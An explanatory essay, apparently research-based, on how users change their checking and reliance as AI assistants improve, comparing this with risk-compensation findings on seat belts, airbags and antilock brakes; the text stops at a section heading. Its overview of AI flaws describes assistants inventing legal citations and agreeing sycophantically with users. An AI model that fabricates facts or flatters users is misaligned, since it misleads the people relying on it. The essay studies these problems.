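# How users adapt their behavior around known flaws in AI assistants

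## What behavioral adaptation is, and what counts as a known flaw

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. They also make mistakes, and people tend to notice this after using them for a while. Some users then check the output more, some stop using the assistant, and some give it more work once they hear that a flaw has been fixed. A developer can measure how often an assistant is wrong before releasing it, but can see how people respond to the errors only once they use it.

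Suppose a lawyer writing a court brief asks an assistant for earlier decisions that support her argument. The assistant returns six, each with a name, a court and a year. She knows that assistants sometimes invent cases. Looking up all six would take much of the time she hoped to save, so she has to decide whether to check them all, check only the ones she doesn't recognize, or file the brief as it stands. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who unknowingly filed a brief citing six cases that did not exist.

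Reliance means acting on an assistant's output, as when a lawyer files a brief it drafted without checking the citations. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish reliance from trust, which is a state of mind. They note that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, so someone with little trust and a deadline may rely on it heavily. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Checking is trying to find out whether an output is right before acting on it, such as by opening the law report or asking a colleague. Exposure is how many tasks a person gives the assistant and how much is at stake in each. A lawyer who drafts every brief with the assistant has far more exposure than one who tries it once a month on a minor motion.

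### Adaptation, compensation and homeostasis

Road safety researchers studied behavioral adaptation decades before today's AI assistants. In 1987, an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development began reviewing how road users behave after safety improvements, and its findings were published as *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990). *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) quotes the report's definition of behavioral adaptation: behaviors "which may occur following the introduction of changes to" the system of road, vehicle and user, and "which were not intended by the initiators of the change".

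Under this definition, a behavior that follows a change counts as adaptation if the designers did not intend it, whether or not it does harm. With AI, the change may be a new assistant, a new version, a repair or a warning label. If a developer adds a warning so that users will check more, the extra checking is intended and so is not adaptation. A user who reads the warning and stops asking the assistant even about things it does well is adapting, and so is one who starts to verify her colleagues' citations too.

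Risk compensation is adaptation in which people take more risk because they feel better protected. In the standard example, drivers with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely. The lawyer would be doing the same if she stopped opening law reports because the new version of her assistant puts a link beside every case. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, explains that the OECD group accepted that compensation happens but chose the neutral word "adaptation" to avoid the theory that surrounded the subject at the time.

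The group also tried to work out when adaptation is likely. By Pfafferott's account, people must notice the effect of a measure, or hear of it, and be able to respond. Direct feedback makes adaptation more likely. Adaptation that harms safety becomes more likely when the change gives people new freedom of action, when it makes them feel safer, and when it can serve another motive, such as enjoying speed. AI assistants meet only some of these conditions. They offer a great deal of freedom and a strong motive in saved time, but the feedback is poor, since users get no signal from an invented case they don't notice. Users would probably respond quickly to news of an improvement and slowly to errors they never find.

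Risk homeostasis, proposed by the Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde, is a much stronger claim. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), Wilde argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. People compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept and become more or less careful until the two match, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) gives the example of a cigarette that is half as deadly. If concern for their health is all that limits how much people smoke, they will smoke twice as many, and the risk to each smoker will return to its original level. On this theory, safer equipment cannot lastingly lower the accident rate per hour of driving, because drivers use the added safety to drive faster or travel more.

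Compensation can cancel any part of a safety gain, while homeostasis requires that it cancel all of it. The evidence for homeostasis is thin. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde, Robertson and Pless present arguments on both sides. One argument in favor is that when countries switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, drivers took more care at first and accidents fell, but the improvement faded as people found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. This shows that people respond to perceived risk, but not that they hold a fixed target level of risk. American road deaths per head of population fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, which is hard for the theory to explain unless the target also fell, and a defender can always say that it did. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, points out that studies comparing accidents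 before and after a safety change can never establish whether individuals have such a target.

The theory also has an exception that matters more for chatbots than for cars. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, actual risk can differ from the target level for long only if people consistently misjudge the risk. Users of AI assistants have good reasons to misjudge it. So even if Wilde's account of drivers is right, a better assistant may not leave the level of harm unchanged. Users who underestimate the remaining errors could end up worse off than before, and users who overestimate them could end up safer than they intended.

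### The flaws that matter here

The flaw most people have heard of is invented facts, often called "hallucination". The assistant makes up a citation, a date or a dosage. This is hard to cope with because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, the false statement comes in the same fluent language as the true ones.

Unjustified confidence is a flaw in its own right. A human adviser who is unsure usually hesitates, and listeners use the hesitation to decide what to check. Assistants tend to write assertively whether or not they have grounds to, and they express uncertainty unreliably, so users either lack this cue or are misled by it.

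Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user. If the lawyer asks whether her argument is sound and the assistant says yes, it may be because the argument is sound or only because it is hers. Users have little reason to suspect sycophancy because it produces answers they like.

The last fault is uneven ability across tasks, which researchers call the "jagged frontier". *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the familiar example of systems that speak dozens of languages but can fail to count the letters in a common word. The gaps change as models improve, but ability is still uneven. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model of November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what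 the user wants. People judge each other's competence by assuming that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easy one, but that assumption does not hold for AI assistants.

### How often leading models guess

Of these faults, invented facts have the clearest current numbers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs. A model may answer each question or decline. The firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it did not know.

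People easily misread a model's guessing rate. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20. Its guessing rate is 50%, because it gave a wrong answer to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. But only 25% of the 80 answers it gave are wrong, and a lawyer deciding whether to rely on one of those answers needs the 25% figure.

The rates for leading models differ by a factor of more than ten. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For four models, the published scores can also be used to estimate how often the model is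 wrong when it gives an answer, because the benchmark's net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The table excludes partial answers. "Effort" is the setting for how much computation a model spends on a question.

| Model (effort) | Guessing rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 4% |
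| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | about 57% | 79% | about 12% | about 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly of the four models, but it still guesses on more than half of the rest. It gives 21 more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about seven more wrong ones. Whether users are better off depends on how many of the wrong answers they catch. Everyday questions probably produce fewer errors than the table suggests, because the benchmark's questions are hard and its October revision dropped those that had become too easy.

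The rates also change quickly, so what a user learned about an assistant in the summer may be wrong by autumn, even though the product has kept its name. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and two months later the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Settings can matter too. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses at a rate of 11% on high effort and 4% on medium.

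### Being told, seeing an error, predicting errors

A known flaw is a recurring fault that the user has been told about, has seen, or has learned to predict. Each kind of knowledge lets the user do quite different things.

Users learn of a flaw most easily by being told about it, in a line under the chat window or a news story about embarrassed lawyers. Such a warning gives the lawyer a general reason for caution but doesn't help her judge the six cases on her screen.

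Seeing an error is more vivid, and it does change behavior. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. This adjustment looks small. If the tool kept failing at the rate participants had seen, a chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents, while the average bid dropped by only six. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions to the tool and may have doubted their skill at it.

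Whether the failures occurred on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference, although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple tasks to put people off more. Their explanation is that people may tolerate odd patterns of error as long as the pattern is clear. For example, people accept that a pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic and can't do anything else, because they know its limits.

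The lawyer would most like to know where her assistant is likely to make errors. If she knew that it was reliable on famous decisions but not on obscure ones, she could check two cases and skip the other four. Such patterns are hard to learn from experience. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to generalize from an assistant's successes and failures in one domain to another. Rare faults are even harder to learn about. Sullivan, Flannagan and colleagues (2016), in *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, note that drivers have trouble noticing and understanding limits that a system seldom reaches. As an assistant improves, its users have fewer errors to learn from, and those who have stopped checking will miss many of the errors that remain.

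### What users may do, and why a model test cannot show it

Users who know of a flaw may rely less on the assistant by asking it less, checking it more or rejecting more of its output. This protects them from wrong answers but also makes them miss some right ones. They may also rely on it more, most plausibly after hearing that the developer has fixed the flaw or after a long run without a visible error. Or they may rely on it selectively, accepting output more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly useful to people who know how to set up its tasks so that its poor judgment does not matter. Selective reliance is the desirable response, but it requires some ability to tell good output from bad, either by predicting which is which or by checking in the right places.

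A benchmark cannot show which of these responses will follow, because it does not involve users. Suppose the lawyer moves from an assistant that is wrong in 21% of its answers to one that is wrong in 7%, and that looking up a case always exposes an invented one. With the old assistant she looked up 80% of the cases, so she missed about four invented ones per hundred. If she keeps that habit with the new assistant, she misses between one and two. If she reads about the improvement and stops looking cases up, she misses seven, more than she did with the old assistant. If she looks up 40%, she is exactly as safe as before, which is where risk homeostasis predicts that she will settle. These figures assume that she uses the new assistant as much as the old one. If she uses it for twice as many briefs, the total number of invented cases she misses doubles at each rate of checking.

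## Separating the effect of the assistant from the user's response

The number of invented cases the lawyer misses depends on how many cases she asks for, how many of those the assistant invents, and how many inventions she accepts. With a price on each miss, the same reasoning covers any assistant:

harm = tasks × share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs accepted × loss per accepted error

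A developer who improves a model changes the share of outputs that are wrong. The user controls the other factors. Her exposure sets the first and last, and her checking determines how many wrong outputs she accepts.

The assistant's effect and the user's response are not entirely separate, because each can influence the other. A developer who puts a link beside each citation makes checking easier, and so probably lowers the share of wrong outputs that users accept. A user who starts bringing harder questions raises the error rate even if the model stays the same. Researchers therefore need to measure the error rate on the tasks people bring to the new version, which may differ from those they brought to the old one.

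Because the factors multiply, moderate changes in behavior can cancel a large technical gain. Suppose a new version makes a third as many errors per task, but users accept wrong outputs twice as often and give it 50% more tasks. One third times 2 times 1.5 is 1, so harm is unchanged.

Multiplying the share of errors a user accepts by the average harm per error can misstate the actual harm. Suppose half of an assistant's errors would each cause 190 units of harm and the other half 10, and a user catches all the serious errors and none of the minor ones. She accepts half the errors, and the average error would cause 100 units of harm, so this method gives 50 units per error, when the actual figure is 5. It is safer to calculate the harm for each type of task and add up the results.

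The formula also leaves out the time users spend checking, the right answers they reject, and the mistakes they would have made on their own. To account for the last of these, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a blind audit of work completed with and without the assistant. An assistant that lets some errors through can still reduce errors overall if people make more when working alone.

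### Direct and indirect effects

Economists who study car safety make the same separation with equations. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set out a model of airbags that, in simplified form, has these two lines:

accident risk = β₁ × airbag + β₂ × speed + other influences

speed = β₃ × airbag + other influences

"Airbag" is 1 if the car has one and 0 if it does not. The direct effect is β₁, the change in risk at an unchanged speed, and it is negative if the device works. β₃ is how much faster people drive once they have an airbag, and β₂ is how much risk each unit of speed adds. Substituting the equation for speed into the equation for risk gives the net effect:

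γ = β₁ + β₂ × β₃

Suppose an airbag would prevent 4 injuries a year per thousand drivers if they didn't change their speed. But they respond by driving 5 km/h faster, and each extra km/h causes 0.4 injuries. The faster driving adds 2 injuries, so the net effect is 2 prevented instead of 4.

Winston and his co-authors had no record of how fast people drove on each trip, so they could estimate only γ. A γ near zero is hard to interpret because drivers may have offset a real gain by taking more risks, or the device may never have had much effect. Distinguishing the two requires a separate estimate of the direct effect, which for cars comes from engineering tests. This estimate is easier to get for an assistant, since a developer can run the old and new versions on the same tasks.

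The airbag model also includes an equation for which drivers get an airbag. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy one, in which case their low accident rate is weak evidence of the airbag's effect. Comparing people who pay for the best assistant with people who use a free one has the same problem.

Adding the two effects works well when risk changes linearly with each. With an assistant, the effects interact, because accepting more wrong outputs matters less when there are fewer of them. This limits the harm, even if users stop checking altogether. If their tasks and stakes stay the same, harm rises only when the new error rate is higher than the share of old outputs that were wrong and went unnoticed. About 4% of the cases from the lawyer's old assistant were inventions that she missed, so if she stops checking, the new one has to be wrong less than 4% of the time to leave her clients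 safer.

### The offset share

The offset share is the part of the direct effect that users cancel:

offset share = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ reduction expected with unchanged behavior)

In the airbag example, the offset share is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, uses an equivalent formula, in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the expected change, so the offset share is −f. Like the OECD group, Evans wanted a neutral term, and chose "human behavior feedback".

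An offset between 0 and 100% means that people's response cancels part of the benefit. In one experiment that Evans describes, drivers waited to cross in front of an oncoming car. A car that accelerated faster would have given them an extra half second of safety margin, but they accepted shorter gaps, which used up 0.37 seconds of it. The offset was 74%, measured in safety margin rather than crashes.

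At 100% the measure achieves nothing, and above 100% it does harm. Evans's clearest example of harm comes from a five-year comparison of 400 painted and 400 unpainted crosswalks, which found that cars hit about twice as many pedestrians in the painted ones, relative to the number of people crossing. The paint seems to have made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

The share can also be negative, which means that adaptation adds to the benefit. This would happen, for example, if one flagged error prompted a user to check her other sources. Evans could offer only an uncertain example from road safety. After the United States imposed a 55 mph limit in 1974, crash rates also fell on roads that the limit did not affect, but too much else changed that year to be confident of the reason.

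### How a better assistant can do more harm

Suppose a user wants to minimize her total costs. An accepted error costs her 100. Checking an output costs 5 and catches 80% of errors, and fixing a caught error is free.

When the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, the user's expected harm from an unchecked output is 10. If she checks, a fifth of the errors still get through, so the expected harm is 2. The effort of checking adds 5, for a total of 7, so she checks. When the error rate falls to 4%, the total is 5.8 with checking and 4 without, so she stops checking and the expected harm rises from 2 to 4.

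If she had kept checking, harm would have fallen by the expected 1.2, to 0.8. Instead it rose by 2, so the offset share is 1 + 2/1.2, or about 267%. Stopping was not a mistake, because her total cost fell from 7 to 4.

Checking is worthwhile when it prevents an average loss of more than 5, which requires an error rate above 6.25%. The table gives results for several possible improvements from an initial error rate of 10%.

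| New error rate | Does she check? | Harm with unchanged checking | Actual harm | Her total cost | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (old version) | yes | 2 | 2 | 7 | – |
| 7% | yes | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 0% |
| 6% | no | 1.2 | 6 | 6 | 600% |
| 4% | no | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 267% |
| 2% | no | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 1% | no | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 44% |

Every assistant with an error rate between 2% and 6.25% does more harm when she uses it than the one that was wrong 10% of the time. The table also shows a weakness of the offset share, which reaches 600% at an error rate of 6% partly because the expected gain was so small. The offset share should therefore always be reported with the actual change in harm.

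The jump appears because this user either checks or doesn't. Lijo instead models someone who can check for as long as she likes, though each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. She stops when another minute is no longer worth it. The error rate that remains depends on how fast she finds errors and how much time she loses by missing one, but not on how many errors there were to begin with. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it loses her ten hours, she stops when about 0.85% of outputs still contain an error. She gets there in about 12 minutes with an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, and in less than one minute with an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time. Lijo concludes that a better model speeds up the work without reducing the errors left in it.

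Risk homeostasis predicts this full offset, but here it arises simply because users save effort by checking less. Once the assistant is wrong less than 0.85% of the time, users stop checking, and further improvements reduce harm one for one. The constant level of harm also depends on the assumed search pattern, and it disappears in Lijo's own tests with other patterns.

Lijo tested some of this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs with nine figures each. According to the prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking every figure saved time on average if the error rate was above 4.5%. When the prompt gave an error rate of 2%, three quarters of the reviews checked nothing. At 5%, just over half checked every figure, and from 10% upward all of them did. Hardly any reviews checked only some of the figures.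 This pattern looks much more like the table than the smooth model, but it is weak evidence about people, because Claude was following time estimates in its prompt and people seldom have such estimates.

Wrong beliefs about the error rate made the results far worse. When the prompt gave the rate as 3% but it was really 30%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt was accurate. Understating the rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per review but added 135 minutes of expected losses.

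### When someone else pays for the error

If the user bears all the consequences of errors and knows the error rate, a better assistant cannot leave her worse off, because she could keep her old habits and have fewer errors to deal with. This no longer holds when part of the loss falls on someone else.

Suppose she bears 75 of every 100 lost and a client bears 25. Checking is now worthwhile for her only above an error rate of about 8.3%. If the assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 8%, she stops checking, and her own expected cost falls from 6.5 to 6. The client's expected loss rises from 0.5 to 2, so their combined cost rises from 7 to 8 even though the assistant has improved.

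Shifting still more of the loss to the client does not make the offset larger. A user who bears only half of the loss would not have checked even at 10%, so an improvement to 4% cannot reduce their checking, and the harm falls from 10 to 4 with no offset.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies the same conflict between a worker and an employer. In the paper's model, a worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result, and the employer has more to lose from a failure than the worker does. Workers who are bad at spotting errors can rationally hand over tasks that they would have done better themselves, and more of them have reason to do so when the system is more capable.

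As an illustration, the paper fits the model to one clinician's readings of 38 diagnostic cases. The clinician got 17 completely right alone and 15 with the AI system's help, but took about a third less time with help. The system alone got 14 completely right. A difference of two cases doesn't show anything about clinicians in general, but the example shows how a loss of quality could be mistaken for a gain in productivity.

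An employer can pay people to keep checking an AI system's work, but Bastani and Cachon find that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. An organization may even prefer a less reliable system because its staff will stay attentive.

A rise in successful work can also hide a rise in failures. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a model in which workers who judge the AI system correctly spend less time on each project as the system improves, take on more projects and complete more of them successfully. The model's formulas also imply more failures. If setting up a project takes one unit of time, a worker without useful AI help successfully completes about 32 of 47 projects in 100 units. With a system that succeeds 39% of the time on its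 own, she completes about 42 of 74, so her failures double from 15 to about 31. The extra failures may be acceptable if they only waste effort, but are much less so if they are wrong dosages. Workers who overestimate the system badly enough can even complete fewer projects successfully than they would alone.

### When compensation exceeds the safety gain

People can also respond to a safer system by using it for riskier things. A model from the debate over catastrophic AI risk shows that this can more than cancel the safety gain, even when everyone judges the risk correctly.

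In the model, outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and an AI company then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The company gets nothing in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. It therefore maximizes

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

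The company's best choice is C = S − k, or no deployment if S is smaller than k. If k is zero, the company raises capability in step with safety work, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work is done. If k is 1, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. Survival is certain at S = 1, because the company deploys nothing, but the chance falls to 61% at S = 2 and 47% at S = 4. This happens because safety work makes a dangerous system worth deploying. Similarly, if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes.

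This result holds only if taking more risk always brings more gain. Airlines soon ran out of such gains, since flying recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes, and later safety work made each flight much safer. So compensation should be strong where fear of accidents keeps people's use far below what they would otherwise want, and weak where their use is already close to that level. The model's author expects compensation to be partial in most real cases, and adds that people often take a while to respond, so early measurements can miss it.

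One critic replied that AI companies are not holding back much at present, and that if they would go nearly full speed anyway, safety work can't make them less cautious and is simply good. The author largely agreed about the present but expected companies to hold back more as systems become more dangerous, and so to offset more of the safety work by taking more risk. Another critic thought that companies and safety researchers disagree more about how much risk there is than about what they want. The author answered that the argument still holds unless they also disagree about how much the safety work achieves. A third reply was to suggest telling people when a measure has reduced risk by less than they believe.

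The critic's point about restraint applies well to everyday assistants. A lawyer who doesn't use her assistant for appeals because it invents cases can change her behavior a lot once that flaw is fixed, while a colleague who already uses it for everything can only check its work less.

### Forecasting the gain from a better model

The easiest mistake is to assume that users will accept a new version's output as often as they accepted the old one's. In the worked example, harm doubled when a new version made 60% fewer errors, but a developer who made this assumption would have forecast 60% less harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past technological disasters, warns against confusing better performance with better safety, partly for this reason. Winston and his co-authors object to press reports that airbags had saved some 3,000 lives, because the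 figure assumes that the same people would have had the same accidents without them.

Until someone has measured how often people accept wrong outputs from the new version, a range describes its harm more accurately than a single figure. If the error rate falls from 10% to 4% and the tasks and stakes stay the same, the harm is 0.8 if users check as before and 4 if they stop checking. The old harm was 2, so the new harm could be anywhere from 60% lower to twice as high.

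## What seat belts, airbags and antilock brakes did to driving

Until a developer has data on how people use a new version of an assistant, the best guide to the likely offset is research on car safety devices. For about sixty years, researchers have compared the number of crashes or deaths engineers expected a device to prevent with what happened once drivers adjusted to it. Their estimates of the offset range from about zero for seat belts to nearly 100% for some effects of antilock brakes, though several of the best-known results are weaker than their reputation suggests.

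### Peltzman and the first safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers install seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and stronger windshields. Engineering studies implied that without these devices 20% more people would die on the roads each year. The economist Sam Peltzman found no such effect in the death statistics. His most confident conclusion, in a 1975 article quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

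*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that Peltzman used US data for 1947 to 1972 to estimate how the death rate depended on alcohol, young drivers, speed, income, the cost of an accident and a time trend. He used the years before the safety rules to project what the death rate would have been without them. The actual rate was about the same as his projection.

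Fewer car occupants died than Peltzman had projected, but more pedestrians did, a shift that the total hid. There were also more accidents that only damaged property. This is what one would expect if people in safer cars drove faster and less carefully, since padded dashboards don't protect pedestrians. In Peltzman's terms, the rules had made "driving intensity" less risky for drivers, so they chose more of it. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, was more guarded about risk-taking itself, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase".

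The finding depends on the projection. The missing gain was 20% over about seven years of regulation, so a projection that understated growth in the death rate by just 1.4% a year would have hidden half of it. Joksch and Peltzman (1976), in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, argued over this kind of model, and Joksch built one for pedestrian deaths to show how such models can be misused. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other researchers who had found that belts and federal standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. A reanalysis of Peltzman's data also found numerous errors, and his model failed to predict death rates even for the years before the rules.

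The result did not hold up with more years of data and a fuller model. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used data up to 1981 and accounted for car weight, the share of trucks, and how much people drove on rural roads and limited-access highways. They too found signs that more pedestrians and cyclists died, but the increase was far too small to cancel out the lives saved inside cars. They wrote that the engineering effects "appear to swamp the behavioural responses".

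Peltzman's theory never required drivers to offset the whole safety gain, as the economist David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, points out on Econlib. When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but not necessarily enough to spend the whole saving. Henderson also told Peltzman at the time that driving more intensely is itself a benefit, because it saves time. Peltzman was asking whether the rules had reduced deaths, a narrower question than whether they had left people better off.

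### Seat belt laws

Seat belts make a better test than the 1960s rules as a whole, because belt laws took effect on known dates and engineers know fairly well how much a belt protects. According to Vrolix, wearing one cuts the risk of death by 40 to 50% in the front seats and by about 25% in the back.

Britain made seat belts compulsory in early 1983. Harvey and Durbin, who studied monthly figures from 1969 to 1984 at Parliament's request, found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not blame drivers for the increase, because other things could have caused it. Britain also introduced breath testing for alcohol at about the same time, which may explain part of the fall in driver casualties.

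The economists William Evans and John Graham found a similar pattern in data from all 50 US states for 1975 to 1987. Belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians, 14.3% among cyclists and 3.4% among motorcyclists. These increases did not cancel the gain, because far fewer people in the United States died outside cars than inside them. Evans and Graham rejected homeostasis but thought that the laws had shifted some of the harm to people outside cars.

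Other studies of crash totals differ on how much seat belts changed driving. Dulisse put the increase in British pedestrian and cyclist injuries at 7 to 13%, but Shannon and Szatmari had already found that part of the increase disappeared once they accounted for how far people drove. In data for 48 states, Calkins and Zlatoper found that belt laws were associated with more deaths overall. But Cohen and Einav (2003), who also studied US laws, found no evidence that higher belt use significantly changed how people drove, and concluded that the laws clearly reduced deaths.

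Watching drivers avoids some of these difficulties. When Newfoundland passed a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, while it hardly changed in Nova Scotia, which had no law. Researchers recorded speeds, following distances, left turns in front of oncoming traffic and stops at amber lights in both provinces. Driving changed similarly in both, except that people in Newfoundland drove more slowly on expressways after the law.

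Two smaller experiments did find compensation among people who had felt the difference between driving with and without a belt. Streff and Geller had volunteers drive go-carts, and those who started without a belt and then put one on sped up. Janssen asked people who normally didn't wear belts to wear them on a 105 km freeway route in the Netherlands, and they drove faster. In a follow-up, new wearers also tended to drive closer to the cars ahead.

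Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, weighed the evidence up to 1991 in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* and put the feedback from belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2, which is an offset of 10% to −20%. A negative offset would mean that buckling up makes people more cautious by reminding them that they might crash. Evans's range leans toward extra caution, and the pedestrian deaths suggest that it may be a little optimistic. Even so, an offset near 100% is very hard to reconcile with the number of car occupants belts have saved.

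### Airbags in Washington State

Winston and colleagues collected records of 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State for 1992 to 1996, because crash totals for a state or country can't show who was driving the safer cars. The drivers described themselves and their cars in a survey, and the state supplied their accident records. The combined data covered 6,234 driver-years, during which 271 people switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes.

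In one study, neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Married drivers were more likely to have both devices, and the researchers found no sign that people with poor driving records sought them out. They concluded that safety-conscious drivers had bought the devices and then offset the added protection by driving more intensely.

The data include too few injuries to support this. The sample contained 614 accidents with only property damage, 16 with a possible injury, and 16 with an evident injury or worse. The model grouped possible injuries with property damage, so only 16 accidents counted as injuries in the estimate of how well airbags prevented them.

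That estimate was a 20% reduction in the risk of injury, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a 69% reduction to a 29% increase. This range is consistent both with airbags working exactly as designed and with airbags having no effect.

Winston and his co-authors also give inconsistent figures for the expected benefit. They compare their 20% with a government forecast that airbags would reduce injuries by as much as 40%, which would mean an offset of 50%, and infer considerable offsetting. But earlier in the paper they give the forecast as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. If 20% is the right figure for injuries, the estimated offset is zero. Even with the 40% figure, the interval for the offset share runs from about −72% to 172%. They acknowledge in a footnote that they can't rule out partial or complete offsetting, but on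 the same numbers they can't rule out zero offsetting either.

Insurance records are not much clearer. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner compared injury claims before and after car models acquired airbags. Claims rose relative to other models in two of the four yearly comparisons and did not change in the other two. Harless and Hoffer later asked whether rental cars had produced the result.

### The Munich taxis

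Antilock brakes work before a crash, and drivers can feel them working. They release and reapply the brakes many times a second to keep the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. A German engineer predicted from crash records of cars without them that fitting them to every car in Germany would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested risk homeostasis in real traffic by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without antilock brakes. Because the drivers didn't choose their brakes, the study avoided a problem that had troubled studies of private cars. German insurers had found more crashes among cars with antilock brakes, for example, but riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy them.

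The researchers collected accident records for 1981 to 1983. Vrolix reports that cabs with antilock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers studied driving behavior and found that drivers with antilock brakes drove faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately, and more often braked very hard or forced other people to take evasive action. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions.

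Evans read the accident records differently, concluding in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the brakes had reduced harm overall, even though the number of crashes stayed the same. Some kinds of crash had become more common and others less common, and the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than those they prevented. On this reading, changes in driving offset well under 100% of the brakes' safety benefit. But when Aschenbrenner and Biehl analyzed a further year of accidents at the same company, they found no difference in severity, and the cabs with antilock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

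The experiment is good evidence that drivers compensated, but much weaker evidence that they compensated fully. A 10 to 15% drop in crashes is hard to detect in one taxi company's records. With two fleets of equal size, researchers would need around 900 crashes in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one eighth. The accident records and the observations of driving also come from different years, so researchers can't tell which habit led to which crash. Taxi drivers are also an extreme case, because they drive all day, get to know their brakes well and earn more by arriving sooner.

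### Antilock brakes in ordinary cars

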